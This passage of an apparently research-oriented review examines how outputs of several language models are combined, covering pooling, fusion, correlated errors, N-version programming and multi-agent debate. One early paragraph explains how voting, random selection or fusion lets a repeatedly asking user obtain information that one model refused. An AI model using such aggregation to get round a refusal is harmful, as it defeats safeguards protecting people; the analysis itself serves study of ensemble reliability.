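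The balance also depends on treating 50 percent as neutral. Someone else might define neutral as the share of the public that favours higher spending, or as the answer that the best economic evidence supports. Even if people agree on what is neutral, the two models may share an assumption that the test doesn't measure, such as that economic growth is the main aim of policy. The ensemble would then keep that assumption while appearing balanced.

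A refusal is harder to average, because the user either gets the information or doesn't. If one of three models refuses and two comply, a majority vote favors complying, and the output doesn't show that any model refused. Choosing one of the three answers at random gives a refusal a third of the time, so a user who keeps asking will eventually get the information. A fused answer might comply and add a warning based on the refusing model's reasons. The text then contains something from every model, but the user still gets the information that one of them refused to give.

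Under logarithmic pooling, the outcome depends on how firmly a dissenting model refuses. If two models comply with probability 0.99 and a third with probability 0.01, the pool complies 82 percent of the time. If the third model's probability falls to one in a million, the pool complies only 18 percent of the time. Linear pooling gives about 66 percent in both cases. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, so in practice the veto is usually partial. Token-level fusion could also trigger a veto by accident, if the software assigns zero to every token missing from one model's vocabulary.

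A fused text can also combine parts that rest on incompatible principles. Its opening might argue that every emitter should pay the same price per tonne because only the total benefit to society matters. A later paragraph, taken from another model, might exempt coal plants because no community should lose out for the benefit of others. A government can't follow both recommendations. Unlike a pooling rule, which always returns one set of probabilities that sum to 1, fusing texts doesn't guarantee a consistent result.

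Preserving the disagreement as a set of probabilities leads to a similar difficulty. Elkin and Pettigrew describe rules that do this, so members at 20 and 40 percent might produce the whole interval between them. They interpret the lower end as the highest price the group would pay for a bet that returns one unit if the event happens, and the upper end as the lowest price at which it would sell that bet. At a price of 0.3, the group would neither buy nor sell. Someone still has to decide what to do when the price falls inside the interval.

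### A system built to keep several perspectives

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system with three modes that closely match concatenating, dominance and averaging. A main model, such as ChatGPT or Meta's Llama 2, works with six smaller community models that comment on the user's question. The researchers made all six by further training copies of one Mistral model on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news outlets and social media. The community models' perspectives differ because of this extra training, so the results are only indirect evidence about models from different developers.

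In the mode for showing a range of reasonable views, the software concatenates all the comments and gives them to the main model with the question, and the main model writes a single response. In the steerable mode, one perspective dominates by design. The user specifies an attribute, such as a political affiliation, and the main model selects the comment that best reflects it and bases its answer on that comment.

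The third mode is meant to match the spread of opinion in a population. The main model reads each comment separately and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The software then takes a weighted average of these probabilities, a method called linear pooling. The weights could be, for instance, the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States. This mode reduced a measure of the distance between the answers and national survey results by 14.9 percent on average. However, every set of probabilities comes from the main model, so if that model leans in one direction whichever comment it reads, averaging won't remove the leaning.

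The researchers also checked how many of the comments reached the final text in the first mode. They used a language model trained to judge whether one passage implies another, and counted a comment as covered if it implied at least one sentence of the response. On average, the responses covered 51.2 percent of the comments. They covered 57.7 percent of those from the social-media models and 44.7 percent of those from the news models, with no statistically significant bias against left, centre or right. Of the sentences in the responses, 33.8 percent followed from none of the comments, so the main model had apparently added them.

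The mode's responses still reflected more of the values that a reference dataset lists for each situation than the main model's own responses did, even when the main model was instructed to include diverse perspectives. With ChatGPT as the main model, the mode's responses covered 29.0 percent of the listed values, and 37.8 percent when the researchers added community models trained on cultural texts from different continents. A system can therefore cover more values than a single model and still drop many of the comments it was designed to include.

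### What the combining methods tend towards

When a system returns only the top-ranked answer, one model dominates each reply. Over many requests the result can look like averaging, because the ranker picks different models, with each weighted by how often it is picked. Adding a fuser moves the system towards concatenating the answers the ranker keeps.

Debate followed by a majority vote tends to remove deviations that only a minority of the models have and to strengthen those that most of them share. The votes are no longer independent because the models have read each other's answers.

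Token-level fusion averages the models' probabilities at each step, which can produce whole replies that neither model would have written alone. Suppose model A would write "tax now" and model B "permits later", and each keeps to its preferred timing even if the text already names the other's policy. If the system samples every word from an equal average of the two, it writes "tax later" a quarter of the time and "permits now" another quarter. Picking one model for the whole answer gives only "tax now" or "permits later".

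Layered systems and other free-text aggregators are the hardest to classify. Suppose three components answer independently with texts y₁, y₂ and y₃, and A is the probability that the aggregator then writes the final text z. The ensemble's probability of producing z is

P(z) = Σ P₁(y₁) × P₂(y₂) × P₃(y₃) × A(z | y₁, y₂, y₃),

where the sum covers every possible combination of the three answers. If the aggregator copies one answer at random, the formula becomes linear pooling. If it returns the most common answer, the formula becomes a majority vote. A language model in this role has no such fixed rule. It might list all the caveats on a medical question, choose a side on carbon taxes and add a consideration of its own on a third question. Its choices can also depend on the length, order and wording of the answers, which the pooling formulas leave out.

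Since A also reflects the aggregator's own training, the ensemble can give answers that none of its component models would give. If none of the three models would ever recommend exempting coal plants, every averaging rule for that yes-or-no choice gives the exemption zero probability, but an aggregator can still add it to the final answer. Researchers can estimate each model's influence by changing its answer, holding the others fixed and measuring how often the final position changes. They need to repeat the test for each kind of question, because an aggregator that gives two models equal influence on taxes may follow just one of them on medical advice.

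## Correlated errors and the limits of cancellation

Averaging cancels deviations only if they differ from one model to the next, so how much an ensemble can cancel depends on where the deviations come from. A single reply's deviation has up to three parts. Shared bias is common to all the models in the ensemble. A family-specific part comes from one developer's data and training methods. Sampling noise is the difference between one reply and the model's average reply to the same question.

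Suppose again that the correct revenue from a carbon tax is $100 billion. Models from every family overestimate it by 10, perhaps because all the developers trained on the same outdated emissions figures. Each family also deviates by about 6 in a direction of its own, and each reply deviates by about 8 more at random. If the parts are unrelated, their squares add up, so the average squared error of a single reply is 100 + 36 + 64 = 200. With m families and k replies from each, it is

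100 + 36/m + 64/(mk).

Averaging sixteen replies from one model lowers the figure to 140, because repetition reduces only the noise. Averaging four replies from each of four families lowers it to 113. Adding more families or replies can't lower it below 100, the square of the shared bias.

Whether a deviation is shared or family-specific depends on which models are in the ensemble. If American developers' models had a deviation that Chinese developers' models lacked, every model in a panel of Claude, GPT and Gemini would share it. If a DeepSeek model were added, averaging could then reduce the deviation.

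### What repeating one model removes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested repetition with a clone group, using OpenAI's o4-mini and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each question they collected 320 answers, each listing a probability for every option. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 32 and compared ten separate groups of each size. Bias was the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance was the scatter around that average.

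The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so groups of 32 had about a thirty-second of the variance of single answers. The bias did not change. If o4-mini leans towards a wrong option, a larger group of copies therefore leans towards it more consistently.

Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is impractical when a model acts in the world, because the model usually can't return to the starting point and try again. For example, an ensemble can average 32 estimates of a tax's revenue, but averaging can't restore a file that an agent has already deleted.

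Repetition also adds little information when noise is a small part of the error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that ten ratings of an item by one model are worth between one and two independent ratings. The formula behind this figure applies equally to clone groups and mixed ensembles.

### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

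Let n models have errors with the same variance σ², and let every pair of models have the same error correlation r. The covariance of each pair is then rσ². The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are n variances and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the summed errors is

nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ².

The average is the sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n²:

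Variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If the models were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be σ²/n. The effective number is the number of independent models whose average would have the same variance as the correlated ensemble:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the same derivation works for votes, where each vote counts as 0 or 1. The table gives some values.

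| Models in the ensemble | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| Ceiling, 1/r | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

As n grows, the variance of the average approaches rσ², so the effective number approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.8, a hundred models reduce variance only about as much as 1.25 independent ones would. Replacing one model in such an ensemble with a less correlated one can reduce the variance more than adding dozens of similar models.

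The formula gives an exact ratio of variances only when the models' errors have equal variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. Suppose two models have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 9. Their plain average has a variance of 2.5, which is worse than the first model alone. The ceiling also assumes that all pairs are equally correlated, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns against applying it to ensembles with a different pattern. In the forecasting tests of *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), for example, xAI's Grok 4 ranked only third on its own but was the hardest model to replace in the best combination, because its correlation with the others was low.

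A high effective number doesn't rule out shared bias either. Correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together from question to question, so it doesn't detect an error that is the same on every question. If three models overestimate every figure by $20 billion, plus unrelated noise, their error correlation is zero and their effective number is three, but their average is still $20 billion too high.

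Majority voting has a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives it by assuming that each model errs when its hidden score falls on the wrong side of a threshold, and that a share ρ of the variation in these scores is common to all the models. If each model is right with probability α, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ) as more models are added, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the models are right 80 percent of the time and ρ is 0.5, adding models cannot reduce the vote's error rate below about 12 percent.

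### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' mistakes. It uses existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both had answered wrongly. Leaving out correct answers keeps two accurate models from looking similar merely because both are often right.

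On the Hugging Face questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 42.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.7 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Helm, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. These are rates of agreement, not correlations, so they can't go into the formula for the effective number.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how the agreement depended on the models' characteristics. Having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and by 2.2 points on Helm. Having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on the Hugging Face questions, while Helm lacked that information for many models. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13.5 points more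 often than two average models on Helm, and about 5 points more often on the Hugging Face questions.

Sharing a developer therefore seems to add little to the overlap that nearly all the models have. Two Helm models of average accuracy from different developers agreed about 27 points more often than chance, and coming from the same developer added only 2.2 points. If these averages apply to current models, replacing a second Claude model with a GPT model would remove only a small part of the overlap.

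Models from different companies may still belong to the same family. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured overlap with a score they call CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

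CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option when each picks according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the same probability for two unrelated models that have the same accuracies as the pair and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right 80 percent of the time on questions with four options, then by chance both would be right 64 percent of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 1.3 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3 percent. If they actually agree 80 percent of the time, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

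An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model was right or wrong, so two models that are always wrong would get a perfect score even if they never gave the same answer. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also treats a model that gives an option 51 percent probability as close to one that gives it 49 percent, even though their top choices differ.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy, so the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, so post-training may contribute to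 it. But the comparison is observational, and capable models from different developers may also share other features, such as the sources of their training data.

The form of the questions can also produce agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Examiners often include an option that looks right to a person with incomplete knowledge, and such an option may attract models from every family. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote doesn't show which model to trust.

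### Correlations in estimates and judgements

Questions that require a number avoid this problem, since nobody supplies a tempting wrong answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) used Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. Fifteen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.51 million answers to 529 of them. The paper measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1 and one ten times too low has an error of −1.

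Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two answers from different models. If the models' errors vary about equally, roughly 59 percent of the variation is common to different models, 32 percent is specific to the individual model and 9 percent is sampling noise. The model-specific share may have little to do with developers, because errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other pairs.

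With these correlations, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, and thirty from different models are equivalent to 1.65. Fortuna and Bertalanič also tested actual groups of thirty copies of the same model. Averaging a group's answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent compared with a single answer. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent if the copies had had no consistent error on any question.

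Part of the shared error came from all 15 models overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones, which pulled their answers towards about a million. This explained only 17 percent of a typical model's consistent error. In the main test, all the models also overestimated on average, though for five of them the result was compatible with no bias. Combining the 15 models left their average bias unchanged, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.87.

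Three rounds of debate within clone groups made the members' answers 93 percent less spread out but changed the consistent error on each question by less than 1 percent. The final answers therefore agreed closely but were almost as wrong as before.

These correlations don't show what causes them. Fortuna and Bertalanič list shared knowledge from similar text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. A wrong entry in the key gives every model the same apparent error. They flagged 5.5 percent of the questions as possibly having wrong entries, but removing these questions changed the models' average error by only 5.3 percent, so mistakes in the key are probably not the main cause.

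Mixed ensembles of larger models show a lower correlation on a different kind of task. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The average error correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The effective numbers for smaller panels drawn from the nine closely followed the formula. On two other datasets, the effective numbers for all nine models were 2.35 and 2.48.

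All nine models disagreed with the majority label on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. Kohli tested whether difficulty could explain the overlap by shuffling each model's errors among pairs that people disagreed on to a similar extent. This kept the effect of difficulty but removed other links between the models, and the average correlation fell to 0.060. Difficulty for people therefore explains little of the overlap, although some sentences may be hard for models but easy for people.

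The models also tended to err in the same direction. On the pairs that all nine got wrong, about half of the mistakes were labeling a pair a contradiction when most people did not. Only 16.5 percent of all the pairs had "contradiction" as the majority label. The models may have misinterpreted the sentences or applied a stricter standard of what counts as a contradiction than most people do.

### Unpredictable outcomes in forecasting

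The highest error correlation between well-known model families comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlation between errors was 0.822 for GPT and Claude, 0.748 for GPT and Gemini, and 0.742 for Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.771.

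For three models with a correlation of 0.771, the formula gives an effective number of 1.18. Spiro gives about 1.3, which matches the ceiling of 1/0.771 for an unlimited number of models. If the correlation reflects shared mistakes, either figure implies that consulting all three models adds little to consulting one.

Part of it doesn't. Let q be the best probability that anyone could have given with the information available, p a model's forecast and o the outcome. The error is then

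p − o = (p − q) + (q − o).

The term p − q is the model's own mistake, while q − o comes from chance and is the same for every forecaster. If two models give heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss of a fair coin, their errors are identical on each toss and have a correlation of 1, even though neither model has made a mistake. Adding another forecaster could not make their average more accurate.

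Spiro's accuracy figures give a rough idea of how much chance contributes to the models' scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. The Metaculus community scored 0.084, and the three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. The community's score includes all the error from what even its forecasters couldn't foresee, so if the models had the same information, chance accounts for at most 0.084 of their scores, or about half.

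Removing that maximum from the models' errors would lower their average correlation from 0.77 to about 0.5 and raise the effective number of independent models from 1.18 to about 1.5, assuming that chance is unrelated to the models' own mistakes. The true correlation of those mistakes is probably between 0.5 and 0.77. But the models may also have lacked news that the human forecasters had, in which case missing information would account for more of the shared error.

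The models may instead have known some of the outcomes, because Spiro collected their forecasts in 2025 and the outcomes dated from 2019 to 2025. Spiro flagged the 27.1 percent of questions on which all three models were correct and extremely confident. Without these questions, the correlation was 0.781, so knowing the outcomes doesn't seem to have produced it.

All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", GPT by 11.8 percentage points on average, Claude by 7.1 and Gemini by 14.0. An equally weighted average of their forecasts would still be 11 points too high. The correlation leaves out this constant bias, so the effective number understates how much the models' errors have in common.

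### N-version programming

Software engineers tested the same idea with N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978. Separate teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If the teams' mistakes are independent, two of three versions will rarely fail on the same input, so the vote hides most faults.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), the programmers worked without contact, and Knight and Leveson tested the versions on a million random inputs. Versions failed together significantly more often than if their failures had been independent. A later analysis traced most of the joint failures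 to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

Developing versions separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently, because some inputs are harder for everyone. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random half of these and on no others, so it fails on 0.5 percent of all inputs. Two such versions fail together on 0.25 percent of inputs, a hundred times the 0.0025 percent expected if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee showed theoretically that engineers can't assume independence when all teams work from one specification, since an ambiguous passage can mislead several of them in the same way.

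In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with programs written by language models. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages, and the researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests. They then simulated majority votes among three or five of the remaining programs, counting a vote as correct only if it passed every test for the problem.

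Voting raised the share of correct solutions from 88 percent for single programs to 90 percent for ensembles of three and 91 percent for ensembles of five. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting would have helped if the programs had failed independently. The actual gain was 43 percent of that amount for ensembles of three and 44 percent for ensembles of five. The ensembles were drawn at random from all the programs, so some contained several programs by the same model.

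Ensembles with at least two different models realised 0.44 of the possible gain with either three or five programs, while clone groups realised 0.27 with three and 0.24 with five. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request made less difference than changing the model. Mixing models therefore removed some of the correlation. Hard tests account for part of the shortfall from the possible gain in both kinds of ensemble, because the calculation treats all tests of a problem as equally hard.

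In this experiment, the stronger models' failures were less similar than the weaker models' failures, contrary to the trend that Kim and Goel and their colleagues found. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that stronger models avoid simple errors that weaker ones share. The measures also differ, because a program can fail on many tests, while a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options. Whether more capable models have more correlated errors may therefore depend on the task.

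Programs can fail in different ways because of the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem about which values on a grid are connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, and ignoring its layout. A measure that compares only failed tests would overstate how much these programs differ.

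Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two versions failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

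The most common fault again involved geometry. The specification requires the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The fault appeared in all three programming languages and in versions from several agent systems. Among pairs of faulty versions from the same system, 34 of 52 (65 percent) failed on exactly the same inputs, and even among pairs from different systems, 87 of 158 (55 percent) did.

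Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups. But one very faulty version, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all single-version failures, and any two sound versions can outvote it. The share without a single failure changed less, rising from 56 percent of versions to 68 percent of groups. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their three members failed on each one.

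### From errors to values

Correlated errors don't by themselves show that models have correlated values. Two models could misremember a country's emissions in the same way but disagree about whether poor households should pay a carbon tax. Models with the same priorities could also make unrelated arithmetic mistakes. A wrong answer key, an unpredictable election or a difficult geometry problem can make models fail together, but these failures don't reveal what the models favour when two considerations conflict.

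Training on the same public text could produce similar errors and similar values, so the error correlations are a reason to look for shared values. But even if models from different developers get the same science questions wrong, they can still disagree about value conflicts, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Some measurements mix shared errors with shared values. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own for a quarter of the 1,800 pairs. They treated their own ratings as correct but noted that such judgements are subjective. The models' differences from these ratings had an average correlation of about 0.65 between models from different developers. This correlation doesn't show whether the models misread the same résumés or agreed with each other, and not with the human raters, about how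 much a degree should count relative to experience.

On questions of value, the choice of target can also create a correlation. Hägele and colleagues note that bias exists only relative to a target, and for open-ended safety questions they measured only how much the answers varied. Suppose someone sets a target propensity for each of many value conflicts, and these targets have a variance of 0.06 across the conflicts. Two models' propensities each have a variance of 0.02 and are uncorrelated with each other and with the targets. A model's deviation is its propensity minus the target, so each model's deviations have a variance of 0.08. Both models are compared with the same targets, so their deviations have a covariance of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.75, even though their propensities are uncorrelated.

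Given that correlation, averaging the two models will do little to bring them closer to the targets. But to find out whether the models share values, researchers have to compare their propensities across many conflicts, without subtracting a target.

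## Whether mixing models beats repeating the best one

Adding a model from another family usually makes an ensemble's errors less correlated, but it can also lower the average accuracy of its members. Engineers could instead run the best available model several times. Which works better depends on how much the average accuracy falls and how much less correlated the errors become.

The squared error of a simple average equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their predictions. Replacing a copy of the best model with a weaker model raises the average error, so the swap helps only if it raises the spread by more.

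Majority votes behave similarly. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time, two others are each right with probability p, and all three err independently. The majority is right with probability 1.8p − 0.8p², which exceeds 0.9 only if p is above 0.75. Two partners that are right 70 percent of the time would lower the majority's accuracy to 86.8 percent. Correlated errors usually raise the threshold for p.

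### Six answers from the strongest model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the Mixture-of-Agents experiment, in which an aggregator writes a new answer from several proposals. The mixed version took one proposal from each of the same six open models. The alternative, which they call Self-MoA, took six proposals from WizardLM, the strongest of the six. Qwen1.5-110B wrote the final answer in both versions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, Self-MoA scored 65.7 percent and the mixed version 59.1 percent. Both versions made seven model calls, but the comparison did not match the calls' length or cost.

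WizardLM scored 53.1 percent alone, while the six models averaged 37.3 percent. Mixing therefore lowered the average quality of the proposals by about 16 points, but the final score fell by less than half that. The aggregator may have discounted the weak proposals, benefited from their variety, or both.

In Wang and colleagues' original test, the mix beat repeated answers from a single model. Li, Lin and colleagues conjecture that their result differs because the earlier test repeated a weaker proposer. Self-MoA still used two model families in Li, Lin and colleagues' test, since WizardLM wrote the proposals and Qwen wrote the text based on them.

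To separate quality from diversity, they built more than 70 sets of proposers from three smaller models: a general Qwen2 model, a Qwen2 model specialised in mathematics and a DeepSeek model specialised in code. They varied the members and the randomness of the answers. Quality was the proposers' average accuracy. Diversity was the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set of outputs effectively contains. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

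final accuracy = α × quality + β × diversity + γ,

with quality and diversity both measured in standard deviations.

| Benchmark | α (quality) | β (diversity) | α / β |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| CRUX, reasoning about code | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Both coefficients are positive, so diversity helps when quality stays the same. The last column shows how much diversity a mix must gain to offset a loss in quality. On CRUX, a mix that loses one standard deviation of quality has to gain more than 3.2 standard deviations of diversity to perform better. The fit is a correlation across one set of small models, and the Vendi score measures differences between answers whether or not any of them is correct.

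With the general Qwen2 model as aggregator, six proposals from the best model for each benchmark beat all 13 mixtures the researchers tried. The margin over the best mixture was 0.1 points on MMLU, 3.8 on CRUX and 0.8 on MATH. Three of the 13 mixtures combined only the two Qwen models, so they did not mix model families.

Mixing can lose to repeating the best model even when the models are about equally good. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B score 66.4 and 66.2 percent on MMLU. Six proposals from Llama led to a score of 71.3 percent, six from Qwen led to 69.0, and three from each led to 70.7. The mixed score was about 0.6 points above the average of the two single-model scores and about 0.6 points below Llama's.

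### Mixed debates compared with clone debates

Debates show much the same pattern. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran three debate methods with agents from a pool of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The pool included Llama, Qwen and InternLM models for text questions, and Qwen, LLaVA and InternVL models for questions with images. LLM Debate follows the basic procedure, Div-MAD makes one agent oppose another, and DMAD gives each agent a different method of reasoning. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

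| Questions and method | Worst clone group | Mixed group | Best clone group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, LLM Debate | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Text, Div-MAD | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Text, DMAD | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Images, LLM Debate | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Images, Div-MAD | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| Images, DMAD | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

Four of the six mixed groups fall between the worst and the best clone groups, one ties with the best, and one beats it by 3.6 points. That win is uncertain because, in the paper's main results, Div-MAD running entirely on Qwen's image model averages 49.5 percent on the same three datasets, which would make the result a tie. Each row used the same debate method, but the researchers did not equalise the number of tokens.

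All six mixed groups scored closer to the best clone group than to the worst. Someone who doesn't know which model suits a task therefore risks little by mixing. Here, mixed groups scored at most 4.9 points below the best clone group, and mixing avoided the losses of 9 to 33 points that an unlucky choice of model would bring. The best clone group is also a demanding comparison, because it can be identified only from the results.

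### One result against four baselines

The main evidence for mixing models in debates comes from Heter-MAD, which sends each call to GPT-4o-mini or Llama3.1-70b at random. Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested it with the simplest debate method. The mixed debate averaged 76.7 percent over nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3 percent for a debate among copies of GPT-4o-mini and 69.9 percent for one among copies of Llama3.1-70b. The 6.4 percent improvement they report is relative to the average of the two single-model debates. In percentage points, the mixed debate gained 4.6 over that average and 2.4 over the GPT-4o-mini debate.

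The benefit of mixing also varied with the debate method. Mixed groups scored 2.3 points higher than the better clone group with Exchange-of-Thought and 0.3 points higher with ChatEval, but 1.7 points lower with AgentVerse. They beat the average of the two clone groups with all four methods.

Debate may also do worse than no debate, so having copies of one model debate each other isn't necessarily the best way to use that model. Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with an instruction to reason step by step, and with self-consistency, which samples several such answers and takes the most common one. Self-consistency needs answers that can match, so they did not use it on the two programming benchmarks. On the other seven, the mixed debate averaged 80.0 percent with the simplest method, based on their scores.

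| Baseline on the same seven benchmarks | Score | Advantage of the mixed debate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the GPT and Llama clone debates | 76.3 | +3.7 |
| GPT clone debate | 77.7 | +2.3 |
| One step-by-step answer from GPT | 79.0 | +1.0 |
| Majority vote over several GPT answers | 80.4 | −0.4 |

The choice of baseline can turn a clear gain into a slight loss. With the programming benchmarks included, a single step-by-step answer from GPT also scores slightly higher than the mixed debate, 77.0 percent to 76.7 percent. OpenRouter's comparison has a related weakness, because its clone group repeated Claude Opus 4.8 rather than the slightly better GPT-5.5.

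### What counts as equal effort

A fair comparison also has to account for the computation used. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers cost as much as a debate. With K agents and T rounds, the debate makes KT calls. From the second round on, each agent also reads the previous answers of the K − 1 others. If r is an answer's share of the tokens in one independent call, the debate costs as much as

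KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers. For three agents and two rounds this is 6 + 6r. If the answer is as long as the question, r is 0.5 and the six-call debate costs as much as nine separate answers. A vote over six answers would then be too cheap a baseline to prove that the debate is better.

A baseline that uses no more computation than a debate can still disprove a gain from debating if it scores at least as well, because giving it more computation could only strengthen the case against debate. Zhang, Cui and colleagues aimed for about six calls per debate but did not match tokens or cost. The vote over GPT answers probably used fewer tokens than the mixed debate, because its calls don't include other agents' answers. If so, the vote's score rules out an advantage for that debate on the average of these seven benchmarks, subject to sampling error.

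Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited published comparisons from nine studies. In 123 cases, a group of agents beat a single answer and a sampled baseline was also available. The group lost its advantage against that baseline in 53 of them. Across all comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines, groups scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the baseline. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the sample probably overstates how often groups fail in the wider literature.

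The audit provides less evidence about mixing than about communication. It includes 180 results from Zhang, Cui and colleagues, which matches the number of combinations of their five debate methods, four models and nine benchmarks. These appear to be the clone debates, so the audit's average for that study, 7.3 points below self-consistency, probably doesn't include Heter-MAD.

An exploratory test in *PACE* combined models from two families, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 250 questions. Mixing them lowered the correlation between correct answers by 0.175 but raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 points. Lower correlation increases the effective number of models, but the vote's accuracy also depends on how accurate those models are.

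### When only the mixed groups gained from talking

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found an advantage specific to mixed groups in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, all small models. Each model first answered alone. Groups of three then exchanged messages averaging seven words for up to ten rounds until they agreed on an answer.

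The models estimated the number of disks in photographs of a jar, rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, rated how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour was, and forecast 44 outcomes of the 2026 football World Cup. On all four tasks, the agreed answer was more accurate than the average of the same group's initial answers. In the jar task, the average squared error on a logarithmic scale fell 16 percent, from 0.195 to 0.164.

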